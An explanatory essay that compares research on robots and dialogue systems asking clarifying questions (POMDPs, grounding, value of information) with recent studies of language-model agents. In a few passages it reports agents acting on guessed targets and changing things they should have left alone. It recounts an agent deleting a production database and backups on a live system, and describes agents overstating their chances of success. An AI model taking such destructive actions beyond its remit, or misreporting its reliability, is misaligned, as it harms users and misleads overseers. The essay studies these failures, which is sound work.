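# What research on robots that ask for clarification offers the design of language model agents

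## Background: machines that ask before they act

A clarification question is a question a system asks a person, before or during a task, to find out what they meant or want. From about 1990 to 2020, researchers on spoken dialogue systems and robots studied when a machine should ask such a question, what it should ask, and how it can tell whether it has been understood. Designers of language model agents now face the same problem. These agents are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, edits or messages, over many steps. At almost any step, the agent can stop to ask or go ahead on its best reading of the request.

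Florence Nightingale, or Flo, was a prototype nursing-home robot from 2000. The robot's microphone was on its body, some distance from the speaker, and picked up background noise. *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, by Roy, Pineau and Thrun, includes a conversation between Flo and a real user. The user wanted to send the robot to the kitchen, but the speech recogniser returned "go it eight a hello", so the robot asked where it should go. The recogniser then returned "the kitchen hello", which contained cues for both a greeting and a trip, and the robot went to the kitchen. Before an earlier trip to the bedroom, it had asked two questions, one to get the destination and one to confirm it.

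A coding agent of 2026 can understand the typed order "clean up the old reports", but several files may fit that description. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 families of software operations tasks, including deleting an old test report, and varied the wording of each instruction while keeping the files and tools the same. The vaguer versions identified the target only by a phrase such as "the old one". Five pairings of agent program and model ran the tasks with nobody approving individual actions. When the instruction fully named the target, agents made the right change and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest target, that figure fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of those runs the agent changed something it should have left alone. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible target from the surroundings and acted on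 it. They asked for clarification in 1.7% to 44.5% of all runs, depending on the pairing. Most of the models were small, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026, but this kind of mistake is still relevant to agent design.

### Three older literatures

Flo's question came out of research on dialogue managers, the parts of dialogue systems that track the conversation and choose what to say or do next. Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025), in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, describe the traditional design, in which the dialogue manager sits between the modules that transcribe and interpret speech and the modules that word and speak the reply. Its input was unreliable. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, put the error rate of speech recognition at 20–30% for non-trivial tasks,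 and the recogniser's confidence scores could not reliably identify the errors. Companies coped by drawing flow charts by hand, which covered perhaps a hundred or a thousand situations.

Roy and colleagues (2000) and Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Spoken Dialogue Management as Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2001), treated conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a system chooses actions with only noisy evidence of the true state, which in this case was what the user wanted. Williams dates the toy systems in this line of research to 2000–2005. By 2010, research laboratories were deploying statistical dialogue systems for public use.

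Research on grounding began with conversation between people. Grounding means making sure, well enough for the purpose, that something said has been understood. What the parties then take each other to know and accept is their common ground. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the best-known account in 1991, and computational versions followed within a year or so. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (Jokinen and Traum, 2026), a summer-school course, goes back to a 1992 classification of feedback signals by Jens Allwood and colleagues and to the levels of dialogue acts that David Traum and Elizabeth Hinkelman proposed the same year. In AI, the word has since also come to mean tying language to documents, databases or sensors. Jokinen and Traum call this knowledge grounding and distinguish it from conversational grounding, which is the sense that matters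 for clarification.

Mixed-initiative interaction, in which either party can take control of what happens next in a shared task, grew out of a debate about desktop software. According to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, an article in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a series of public debates in the late 1990s set the total automation of users' needs by intelligent agents against user control through graphical interfaces. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the two and showed how with LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings. Unlike Flo, an assistant of this kind must decide whether to act, ask or stay out of the way even when nobody has given it an order.

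### Three kinds of uncertainty

A system can be unsure what a person wants for different reasons, and a question that resolves one kind of uncertainty may not reduce another.

Recognition noise is uncertainty about whether the system heard the words or read the gesture correctly. Williams reprints a call in which a travel system asked for the caller's full name, misheard the reply as "Athens in Akron", and then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller's reply was fine, so asking the caller to repeat it or to confirm the doubtful word would have been enough.

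Ambiguity is the uncertainty that arises when a correctly received request has more than one reasonable meaning. For example, "Delete the old one" is ambiguous in a folder with three old reports. Hearing the request again does not help, but the user presumably knows which report they meant and can say so.

Underspecification is uncertainty that arises because a request leaves out something the task needs, which the person may not have decided yet. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes a software agent that tells another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM. The other confirms, but the meeting goes wrong because they never agreed on a time zone. In a case like this, the person may not have formed an intention yet. The question then has to prompt a decision, and the person may need information or time to make it.

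The field uses these terms more loosely. Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified whenever it leaves the operation, the object or the scope unstated, which includes most of what counts as ambiguity under the definitions above. Their results still give some reason to keep underspecification and ambiguity separate. Agents asked about the target more often when it was less certain. As the wording of the intended action grew vaguer, they asked more often at first and then less often. The agent program Claude Code, running the model Claude Haiku 4.5, asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1% at the third of four levels, and 49.6% at the vaguest. To explain the drop, Ji and colleagues argue that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and easily ask which one is meant, but a vague intention leaves it nothing definite to ask about. The results fit this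 explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the mechanism.

The older systems dealt mainly with speech recognition errors. Roy and colleagues say that their method handles utterances both "noisy and ambiguous", but the ambiguity in their printed conversation comes largely from the recogniser, which produced "the kitchen hello", a phrase the user is unlikely to have said. Typed input removes this source of doubt, and speech recognition has improved a great deal, though it is still imperfect. Kennington and colleagues report very low error rates on common benchmarks but mixed results on conversational speech, and a robot's microphone can still pick up the robot's own voice.

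Language model agents mainly face ambiguity and underspecification, and fluency with language does not protect them from either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given underspecified queries often choose one interpretation and answer confidently. Prompting did not fix this, as the prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) traces the weakness to training, which mostly teaches models to answer rather than to judge when they lack information they need.

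### The robot and the coding agent compared

The kind of uncertainty is only one difference between Flo and a present-day coding agent.

| | Nursing-home robot, 2000 | Coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input channel | Speech, through a microphone on the robot | Typed text, together with files and the output of tools |
| Possible goals | A hand-built model with 13 states, such as wanting the time or wanting the robot in the kitchen | Whatever the user can put into words |
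| Possible actions | 20, of which 10 clarify or confirm | Any shell command, file edit, tool call or message |
| Possible answers | 16 observations: keywords, and a category for nonsense | Free text, which may change the request or admit to having no preference |
| Length of task | A few turns | A loop of actions and results that may run for many steps |
| Undoing a mistake | A wrong reply is an irritation; a wrong journey costs more, but the robot can drive back | From an edit that is easy to reverse to the permanent loss of data |

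Flo is a small example for its period. Williams estimates that practical telephone systems often had 10<sup>10</sup> or more possible actions, and one commercial recogniser for American cities and states had to distinguish about 30,000 things a caller might mean. Designers could still build these large sets from parts they had written down beforehand, such as cities, dates and forms of question. The goals and actions were enumerable, meaning that someone could list them all in advance and give each one a probability or a value. No one can make such a list for a request like "clean up the old reports" in a repository that the agent has not yet opened.

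The last row of the table is just as important. Flo's designers accounted for serious mistakes by penalising a journey to the wrong room far more heavily than a needless question, but an agent can now do far more damage. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, as Ji and colleagues recount it, an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for trials. It acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on it.

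### Whether the older results apply

Several groups have urged designers of language model agents to return to this work. İnan and colleagues make the plainest appeal. They argue that dialogue is part of planning and that an agent should be able to choose a clarifying question as it chooses any other action, as dialogue managers of the 2000s could. They describe their paper as conceptual rather than empirical, and one figure they rely on, that GPT-4 produced 60% fewer correct disambiguations than people, dates from 2023 and describes a model long since superseded. Kennington and colleagues make a similar case for more than 25 years of research on incremental dialogue, in which a system processes speech word by word and can revise its interpretation as it goes. In *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) observe that language agents typically do not hold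 an interactive dialogue with the user, and propose combining them with dialogue systems.

The complaint extends beyond dialogue. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) objects that discussions of "agentic AI" overlook decades of research on autonomous agents. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) suggests starting from a traditional agent and using language models for particular parts.

Others think that much of the older dialogue system design deserved to be dropped. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, argue that the modular design, with its separate state tracker and policy, accumulates errors, generalises poorly and takes too much effort to adapt to each new use. *A Context Alignment Pre-processor for Enhancing the Coherence of Human-LLM Dialog* (2026) accepts that classic state tracking suits well-defined tasks such as booking tickets, but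 argues that in open-ended collaboration the user's intent changes and takes shape during the conversation, so slots (named blanks with known lists of possible values) cannot capture it.

Some work takes an intermediate position. *Latent-IM* (2026) credits the classical systems with an explicit account of states and actions but criticizes them for tying it to particular domains. It tries to recover a dialogue state from the internal activity of a language model. Jokinen and Traum asked their students "Can LLMs Manage Grounding?" and offered both "no" and "yes" as answers.

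The participants in this debate are often talking about different things. Xu and colleagues object to modules and the labour of building them. Their objections don't address whether a system that is unsure of its instructions does better to ask, a question a designer would still face after removing every slot. It therefore makes more sense to test each older finding separately than to accept or reject the work as a whole. This means listing the premises on which the finding rested, checking which of them hold for a language model agent, and then looking for direct evidence from such agents.

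Direct evidence is needed even when a premise of an earlier argument plainly fails for language model agents. Williams explains that directed questions ("Which city are you leaving from?") are slower than open ones ("How may I help you?") but more reliable. Open questions can shorten a call when speech recognition is accurate, but they draw more complex replies, which lead to more recognition errors. Typed input removes that problem. However, Li and colleagues found that vague questions fail to recover the missing information, so there may be a case for directed questions even when users type.

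Showing that agents would do better if they asked more requires comparing results with and without the user's answer; evidence that they seldom ask is not enough. Li and colleagues build such a comparison into training. They reward a question based on how much more probable the correct answer becomes, according to a fixed reference model, once the user's reply is available. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed the strongest rival method on three benchmarks, although that rival used a larger model. All three benchmarks test question answering, where a wrong guess produces only a wrong answer, not an action such as deleting data.

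## Tracking what the person wants as a set of probabilities

When a robot hears "go it eight a hello", it can act on the most likely meaning, or it can keep track of several possible meanings and their probabilities. The POMDP research mainly found that systems make fewer mistakes when they keep the probabilities. That result depended on an assumption about speech recognition errors that does not hold for typed requests.

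### The model and its update rule

Earlier statistical dialogue managers used a Markov decision process (MDP), a simpler relative of the POMDP in which the system always knows the current state. The state typically described the system's own progress, such as how close it was to booking a flight. Roy and colleagues turned this round and made the user's intention the state. For dialogue, a POMDP has seven parts:

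- States, *s*, are the things the user might want, such as sending Flo to the kitchen.
- Actions, *a*, are everything the system can do. A question is an action, just as a journey is.
- Transition probabilities, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give the chance that the user's intention changes from *s* to *s′* after action *a*. Once Flo has told the time, the user may want something else.
- Observations, *o*, are what the recogniser reports after the user speaks. For Flo these were keywords.
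- Observation probabilities, P(*o* | *s′*, *a*), give the chance of each report if the user now wants *s′* and the system has just done *a*.
- Rewards give the value of taking each action in each state.
- The initial belief gives the probability of each state before anyone has spoken.

The system's belief state, *b*, assigns a probability to every intention. After each action and each report, the system revises it by Bayes' rule:

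*b′*(*s′*) = P(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ P(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum carries the old belief forward, allowing for the chance that the user's intention has changed. The observation probability then raises the probability of intentions that made the report likely and lowers that of the others. Dividing by P(*o* | *a*, *b*), the overall probability of the report, makes the new beliefs add up to one. A planner computes in advance which action brings the most long-term reward for each possible belief, so the system needs no special rule for asking questions. It asks when the likely change in its belief is worth the penalty for asking.

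Suppose Flo gives the kitchen and the bedroom a probability of 0.5 each, and the user's wish stays the same. The recogniser reports "kitchen" with probability 0.7 if the user wants the kitchen and 0.2 if the user wants the bedroom. After one such report, the probability of the kitchen is 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.10), or about 0.78. If Flo asks the user to repeat the request and the recogniser reports "kitchen" again, the probability rises to about 0.92. Each "kitchen" report multiplies the odds of the kitchen by 3.5, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.2.

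This arithmetic is correct only if the recogniser's errors are independent. Suppose that half the time the recogniser repeats its first report because the same accent or background noise misleads it again. The second "kitchen" then has a probability of 0.85 if the user wants the kitchen and 0.6 if not, so the belief rises only from 0.78 to 0.83. If the recogniser always repeats its first report, the belief stays at 0.78 however often the user speaks.

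### Trials with a robot and by telephone

Roy and colleagues measured Flo's uncertainty about the user's intention by entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many intentions and low when one dominates. In the conversation they printed, the user wanted Flo to go to the bedroom. One garbled report left the entropy at 1.839, and Flo asked the user to confirm the place. The next report contained the word "bedroom", the entropy dropped to 0.194, and Flo set off.

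Roy and colleagues could not compute an exact solution even for Flo's 13 states, so they planned with a compressed belief consisting of the most likely state and the entropy. In 100 simulated dialogues, their POMDP manager averaged a reward of 18.6 per action and 230.7 per dialogue, against 3.8 and 49.7 for a conventional MDP manager that tracked one hypothesis. Its reward also varied less between dialogues, with a standard deviation of 77.4 against 193.7, but it took longer to reach the goal.

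The simulation favoured the POMDP manager by drawing the users' intentions and words from the same hand-built model that the manager had planned with, so its plan used the exact rate at which it would mishear them. Roy and colleagues interpreted the figure of 18.6 as meaning that the manager chose correctly about 95% of the time, but this is hard to reconcile with their printed conversation, in which a correct action earns 100 points.

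Three people then tried both managers in random order. They marked each of the robot's actions as correct (100 points), a relevant question (−1) or wrong (−100).

| | Reward per action, POMDP / MDP | Errors per request, POMDP / MDP | Time to fill a request, POMDP / MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 52.2 / 24.8 | 0.10 / 0.55 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Person 2 | 36.95 / 6.19 | 0.10 / 0.825 | 2.5 / 1.86 |
| Person 3 | 49.72 / 44.95 | 0.18 / 0.36 | 1.63 / 1.42 |

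The recogniser did worst with the second participant's speech. With this participant, the POMDP manager took longer but made about an eighth as many errors. The recogniser worked well for the third participant, and the two managers earned similar rewards. Three participants are too few to prove much, and Roy and colleagues called the trial preliminary, but the pattern fits their theory that the two methods should behave identically as speech recognition becomes perfect.

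They criticized their own system as "overly cautious" because it asked one verification question after another until it was completely certain, and they suggested penalizing each further question more than the last. They also criticized how heavily its behaviour depended on probabilities and rewards they had set by hand.

*Investigating Clarification Strategies in a Hybrid POMDP Dialog Manager* (Varges, Quarteroni and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger comparison, conducted by telephone. Twenty people used a tourist information system with POMDP policies. Another 20 used a system with hand-written rules, which decided whether to ask for clarification by comparing the recogniser's confidence with fixed thresholds. The POMDP system had a separate small POMDP for each kind of information, such as a place or a month, and the planner produced different strategies for them. It asked once and checked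 once for some kinds, while for others it checked the same value twice or asked the whole question twice before checking.

In both systems, 74% of the values first recognised were right. After clarification, this rose to 83% with the POMDP system and 78% with the rule-based system, but the difference was not statistically significant. The POMDP system also needed more turns for a lodging task, 23.0 on average compared with 13.7 for the rule-based system. The POMDP system's precision in recognising "yes" and "no" fell from 0.96 to 0.87, and Varges and colleagues suspected that the long calls were making people impatient.

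### Where the probabilities came from

Numbers set by hand could not work for a system with thousands of possible values, so later designers used the confidence scores that the speech recogniser attached to its hypotheses. Developers fitted models to labelled speech to turn these scores into probabilities. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review by Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), identifies the field's two motives as making systems robust to recognition errors and sparing developers from writing dialogue managers by hand.

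Two studies of spoken dialog systems in public use showed how much tracking depends on these estimates. Williams's *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* examined a telephone system that needed bus routes, stops, dates and times from callers. The system kept a probability distribution over many values for each of the four, where a conventional system would have kept only the speech recogniser's top guess. This raised accuracy for two of them and unexpectedly lowered it for the other two. Williams's *A Critical Analysis Of Two Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems In Public Use* also found mixed results, and traced the losses mainly to inaccurate parameters, poor confidence scores and correlated recognition errors. Correlated errors are also the problem in the kitchen example, where a tracker that assumes errors are independent gives a probability of 0.92 when the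 evidence supports only 0.83.

A language model agent that reads typed text has no recogniser and so no recognition score. The easiest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agents had less information beforehand. The difference was not always significant.

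In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) found the same overconfidence in five models working on shopping, household and web tasks. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. On the household tasks, multiplying together an agent's confidence at every step gave a score that predicted failure very well, but the score mostly measured the length of the run, and failed runs were longer. Replacing the confidences with random numbers predicted failure about as well.

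Calibration is only part of the difficulty. A speech recogniser's score covered only which words the user had said, while an agent's stated confidence combines uncertainty about the user's meaning, the state of the files, the difficulty of the task and the agent's own competence. The agent therefore can't tell from a low number alone whether to ask the user, look something up or give up.

### Why asking again loses its use

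In Roy and colleagues' limiting case of perfect hearing, which typed text resembles, a belief state brings no advantage. But this result also depends on the fact that a request to Flo, once heard correctly, left nothing to interpret. Even an incomplete request, such as an order to go somewhere that named no destination, had its own state in the model and a question to go with it. Perfect hearing therefore gave the robot perfect knowledge of the state.

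In earlier experiments by Varges and colleagues, the value of a clarification question depended closely on noise. An MDP manager that learned from rewards gradually stopped asking these questions when there was no noise, because they did not improve the outcome. When noise was extreme, it tended to end the conversation at once. Such a system could learn a good deal about mishearing, but nothing about requests that are heard correctly and are still unclear as instructions.

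Under the update rule, repeating an ambiguous request does not help. If a folder holds two old reports, the user is about equally likely to type "delete the old one" whichever one they mean, so the ratio is 1, compared with 3.5 in the kitchen example. The agent's belief stays at 0.5 however often it rereads the sentence or the user repeats it. Only different words can change that belief, and the user will supply them if the agent's question makes clear what is in doubt.

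Designers of language model systems give a model the same prompt several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. *Semantic entropy*, a common measure of this disagreement, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if five samples all give the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable.

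Ambiguity produces this kind of false agreement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, using 539 matched sets of three questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a necessary detail, so no reading was more defensible than the others. The paper scored each measure by how well it ranked good responses above bad ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.444 when the ambiguous ones were added. Every other measure's score also fell.

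The reason for the fall matters more than its size. When a question had several good answers, the samples varied, so the uncertainty scores were too high. When a question was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the same reading each time, so the samples agreed and the scores were lower than for plain wrong answers. Resampling showed how the model tends to interpret a question, which gives no information about what this particular user meant.

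The models in the study also almost never asked for clarification, but they were instructed to provide only the answer, so that result is weak evidence of what they would do if free to ask. The five models are old by the standards of late 2026, but a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only measures that don't require token probabilities, found the same decline.

### Keeping several hypotheses

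The other half of the older method, keeping track of several interpretations at once, does not depend on noise, and several groups have returned to the formalism. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to question users before a long research task. It treats the user's complete intent as the hidden state and clarification questions as the actions, and it assumes that the intent stays fixed. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets the intent change from turn to turn, which the original model already allowed through its transition probabilities.

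A problem can be formulated as a POMDP without the agent keeping a belief state. *IntentRL*'s policy, for example, chooses the next question directly from the dialogue history. Agents on long tasks often compress their history into a summary, and *Agent-BRACE* (2026) observes that such a summary reduces the belief to a single best guess, as the MDP managers did. It instead keeps the belief as text with a stated probability attached, and trains one module to maintain the belief and another to act on it. *Agent-BRACE* deals with uncertainty about the state of the agent's surroundings, but a summary can lose uncertainty about a user's wishes in the same way. If it records "user wants the March report deleted", it leaves out the agent's doubt about which report the user meant.

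Other work splits the single confidence score by source of uncertainty, scoring doubt about the request separately. Matsnev's method does this with prompting alone. Before each action, the agent rates how underspecified the user's goal is, from 0 (one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing), and it must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher. It then rates its confidence in the action separately. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks and revealed the full goal if the agent asked. For example, a request to put a mug in a particular place became "put a mug somewhere".

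The usual summary of such a test is the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that it asked. On the household tasks, the separate rating raised average F1 by 73% over a prompt that asked for one confidence score, to about 0.68. That is barely higher than the 0.67 or so that an agent would score by asking every time, since half the tasks were incomplete. The ratings did carry some information, because the agents were right about whether to ask in 68% of household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. On the shopping tasks, they were right 49% of the time.

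The ratings also differed in meaning between models. With the threshold raised to 0.75, DeepSeek-v3.2 reached an F1 of 0.88 on the household tasks, but GPT-5.1 fell to 0.07 because it rarely gave a rating that high. A designer therefore cannot use one threshold for both models, as they could if the ratings were true probabilities.

Although clarification improved, average task success across all the benchmarks and models fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the separate rating. Matsnev attributes the fall to the agents' limited capacity for reasoning, some of which they used to consider whether the goal was complete. Some individual drops were much larger. DeepSeek-v3.2's success on the incomplete household benchmark fell from 54.0% to 22.9%.

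Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, avoid asking the model for a rating. Their system, ProUR, prompts a model five times for an interpretation of the user's goal and estimates, for each interpretation *k*, a probability distribution *p*<sub>*k*</sub> over the agent's next action. With H for entropy and *p̄* for the average of the distributions, it computes two quantities:

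Doubt about the user's goal = H(*p̄*) − average of H(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Doubt about the world = average of H(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

An agent told to "delete the old one" might consider two interpretations. If the agent would certainly delete report A under one and report B under the other, each distribution has an entropy of 0, but their average is an even split with an entropy of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). All the doubt is about the goal, so ProUR asks the user. If the user wants the March report deleted under both interpretations, but the agent can't tell whether that is A or B, each distribution is an even split. All the doubt is about the world, so the agent should open the files. ProUR deals with doubt about the goal first, because what it needs to look up may depend on the user's answer.

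This distinction mattered little in Flo's dialogue model, where the main uncertainty was about the user, but it matters a great deal for an agent with tools. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 points at which agents lacked information in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and found that the agent could look up the missing facts in 89.1% of cases. The share will differ elsewhere, since customer service involves many database records and company rules, but an agent that asked the user about every uncertainty would often be asking for something it could look up.

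With ProUR, the agent completed 28.17% of the tasks, compared with 17.40% without it, and used fewer steps. A version that could only question the user reached 25.15%, and one that could only check facts reached 22.85%. ProUR's lead over the version that only questioned the user is about five of the 165 tasks (115 shop and 50 airline), so the evidence that routing is better than simple questioning is tentative. The gain over the unaided agent is more secure, and it also appeared with stronger agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, rose from 37.12% to 48.20%. Most of that rise occurred even when an untrained model wrote the questions, which suggests that the gain comes more from the method of deciding when and where to ask than from training the question writer.

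ProUR's hypotheses come from a language model, and if all five interpretations contain the same mistake, the measured uncertainty about the goal is zero. Asking for interpretations directly may make this less likely than asking for answers, but the user's real intention may still not be among them. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) estimates ambiguity by paraphrasing the prompt and checking whether the answers change. This test can also miss ambiguity, because if a paraphrase keeps "the old one" vague, the model may choose the same report every time.

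Even an imperfect signal of ambiguity can be useful. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding such a signal to ordinary uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model, measure and dataset tested. The method needs training examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many fields do not have.

### Whether models know they have enough information

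A POMDP manager stops asking when its belief makes another action more valuable. A language model agent has to judge for itself when it has enough information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* They built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of these, the researchers could calculate exactly how many missing facts a model needed to narrow the possible answers to one. The models could ask for one fact per turn and answer at any point.

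The models were much better at detecting that information was missing than at judging how much. In the logic problems, they labeled an incomplete problem complete only 0.6% of the time. But when a problem lacked two facts, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. When told to choose the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or 20% with three. Telling them the correct number of facts helped only a little.

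Many of the models then stopped asking too soon. They solved the same problems when Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing facts, so their logic was not at fault. A poor first question did little harm so long as the second was useful. When more facts were missing, the models that gathered enough information tended to be those that kept asking longer. These models answer while several possibilities remain, whereas Flo kept asking after it had a good idea of the answer.

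Huang and colleagues also tested how well models use evidence, separately from how well they gather it. They gave different models the same finished set of questions and answers from a game of Twenty Questions and asked each to name the hidden object. Some models succeeded more often than others, so some had failed to narrow the possibilities as far as the answers allowed. The POMDP managers did this narrowing by formula. During the game, most models ruled out candidates quickly at first, then more slowly once only a few similar ones were left.

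Success on a task can hide these weaknesses. In one medical benchmark that Huang and colleagues examined, a model with 30 billion parameters answered 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. Their own problems prevent such guessing by pairing the same opening with different hidden answers. But these problems are still easier than real use, because the program that answers the model's questions always has the missing fact and supplies it, or in Twenty Questions says that neither yes nor no fits. A person can't supply the missing fact if they haven't chosen a time zone yet or have forgotten which report is which.

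## Weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

A system can use its belief state to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Whether it should ask also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble the question would cause. A coding agent that is 90% sure which report the user means can reasonably open it without asking, but has much more reason to ask before deleting it. Value of information, a measure that decision theorists developed in the 1960s, puts these considerations on one scale. It is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting, rather than acting now.

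### Value of information and two simpler rules

The calculation needs a utility for each combination of state and action, meaning a number for how good the result would be. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected utility of the best action under belief *b*, and let *b*<sub>*y*</sub> be the belief after the user gives answer *y*. Then:

Value of a question = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) *V*(*b*<sub>*y*</sub>) − *V*(*b*)

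The system estimates the value of the best action after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the expected value of acting now. It asks the question if the difference is greater than the penalty for asking. If the same action is best after every answer, the question has no value, however much the system would learn from it.

Many designers use a simpler rule, a fixed confidence threshold such as 0.9, which treats opening a report and deleting it alike.

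Others choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, for example, scores a question by how far the answer shifts the model's probability towards the user's true goal. Such a score discourages vague questions. But Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that it can favour a question irrelevant to the task, because it doesn't depend on what the agent will do with the answer.

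*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans the most profitable blend of candy from records that contain some wrong prices. The best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the recorded price of glucose syrup were right, and $5,110 if the recorded price of maltose were right. Learning the true price of maltose changes the best blend, but learning the true price of glucose syrup only corrects the profit forecast by $450, so it doesn't help the agent choose a blend.

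The example comes from a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver calculated how much a planner could lose by not knowing it. Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that mattered with similar-sounding ones that made no difference. In one task, an early return time for vehicle 1 changes the best plan, but one for vehicle 2 does not.

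Current models barely distinguished the facts that mattered from the look-alikes. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the look-alikes before submitting a plan. This small preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?", though that question might work well with a real colleague. This restriction makes the benchmark harder than some real conversations, but it applied to both kinds of fact, so it can't explain why the models failed to distinguish them.

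### A robot that asks "this one?"

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, built one of the clearest examples of this trade-off in 2017. A person asked a Baxter robot for one of six objects on a table, using speech and pointing. The objects were two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons, so the word "spoon" still left two candidates. The robot could wait for more evidence, pick an object and end the interaction, or point at an object and ask "this one?" Its model, FETCH-POMDP, gave these rewards:

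| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick the right item | +10 |
| Pick a wrong item | −12.5 |
| Point and ask | −6 |
| Wait | −1 |

The table implies a threshold for asking, though Whitney and colleagues do not state it. Suppose that only two items are possible and the robot gives the likelier one a probability of *p*. Picking that item has an expected reward of 10*p* − 12.5(1 − *p*), or 22.5*p* − 12.5. Pointing at it to ask carries a penalty of 6, but a truthful answer identifies the right item, because "no" means the other one. The robot then receives 10 for picking correctly, so asking yields 4 in total whatever the value of *p*. It should ask when 22.5*p* − 12.5 is less than 4, or when *p* is below about 0.73. This calculation does not discount later rewards and leaves out the option of waiting.

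In general, with two candidates and a truthful answer, the system should ask when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the difference in score between a right and a wrong result, exceeds the penalty for asking. The difference here is 22.5 points. If picking a wrong item lost 100 points instead of 12.5, the difference would be 110, and the confidence below which the system should ask would rise to about 0.95. Reducing the penalty for asking from 6 points to 1 would have much the same effect.

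The threshold also depends on how much uncertainty an answer would remove. If there is a third candidate, and the remaining probability is split evenly between the two less likely items, a "no" leaves two items and the robot has to ask again. By the same arithmetic, the threshold falls from 0.73 to about 0.64.

A threshold of 0.73 would therefore be right for one combination of stakes, burden of asking and number of candidates. While that combination stays the same, a well-chosen threshold leads to the same decisions as calculating the value of information. The calculation helps only when the combination changes, as it does for a coding agent that reads a file at one step and deletes one at the next.

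Sixteen people tried the robot, each making 54 requests. For half of the requests, the objects were far apart and easy to distinguish by pointing. For the other half, the objects were close together and the person stood farther away. Whitney and colleagues compared FETCH-POMDP with a robot that never asked questions and with one that always asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% confident.

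Across both layouts, FETCH-POMDP was 2.17 seconds (25%) faster than the robot that always asked, and it was 2.1% more accurate on average. With the objects close together, it was 11.1% more accurate than the robot that never asked. It also took about half a second longer, but that difference was not statistically significant.

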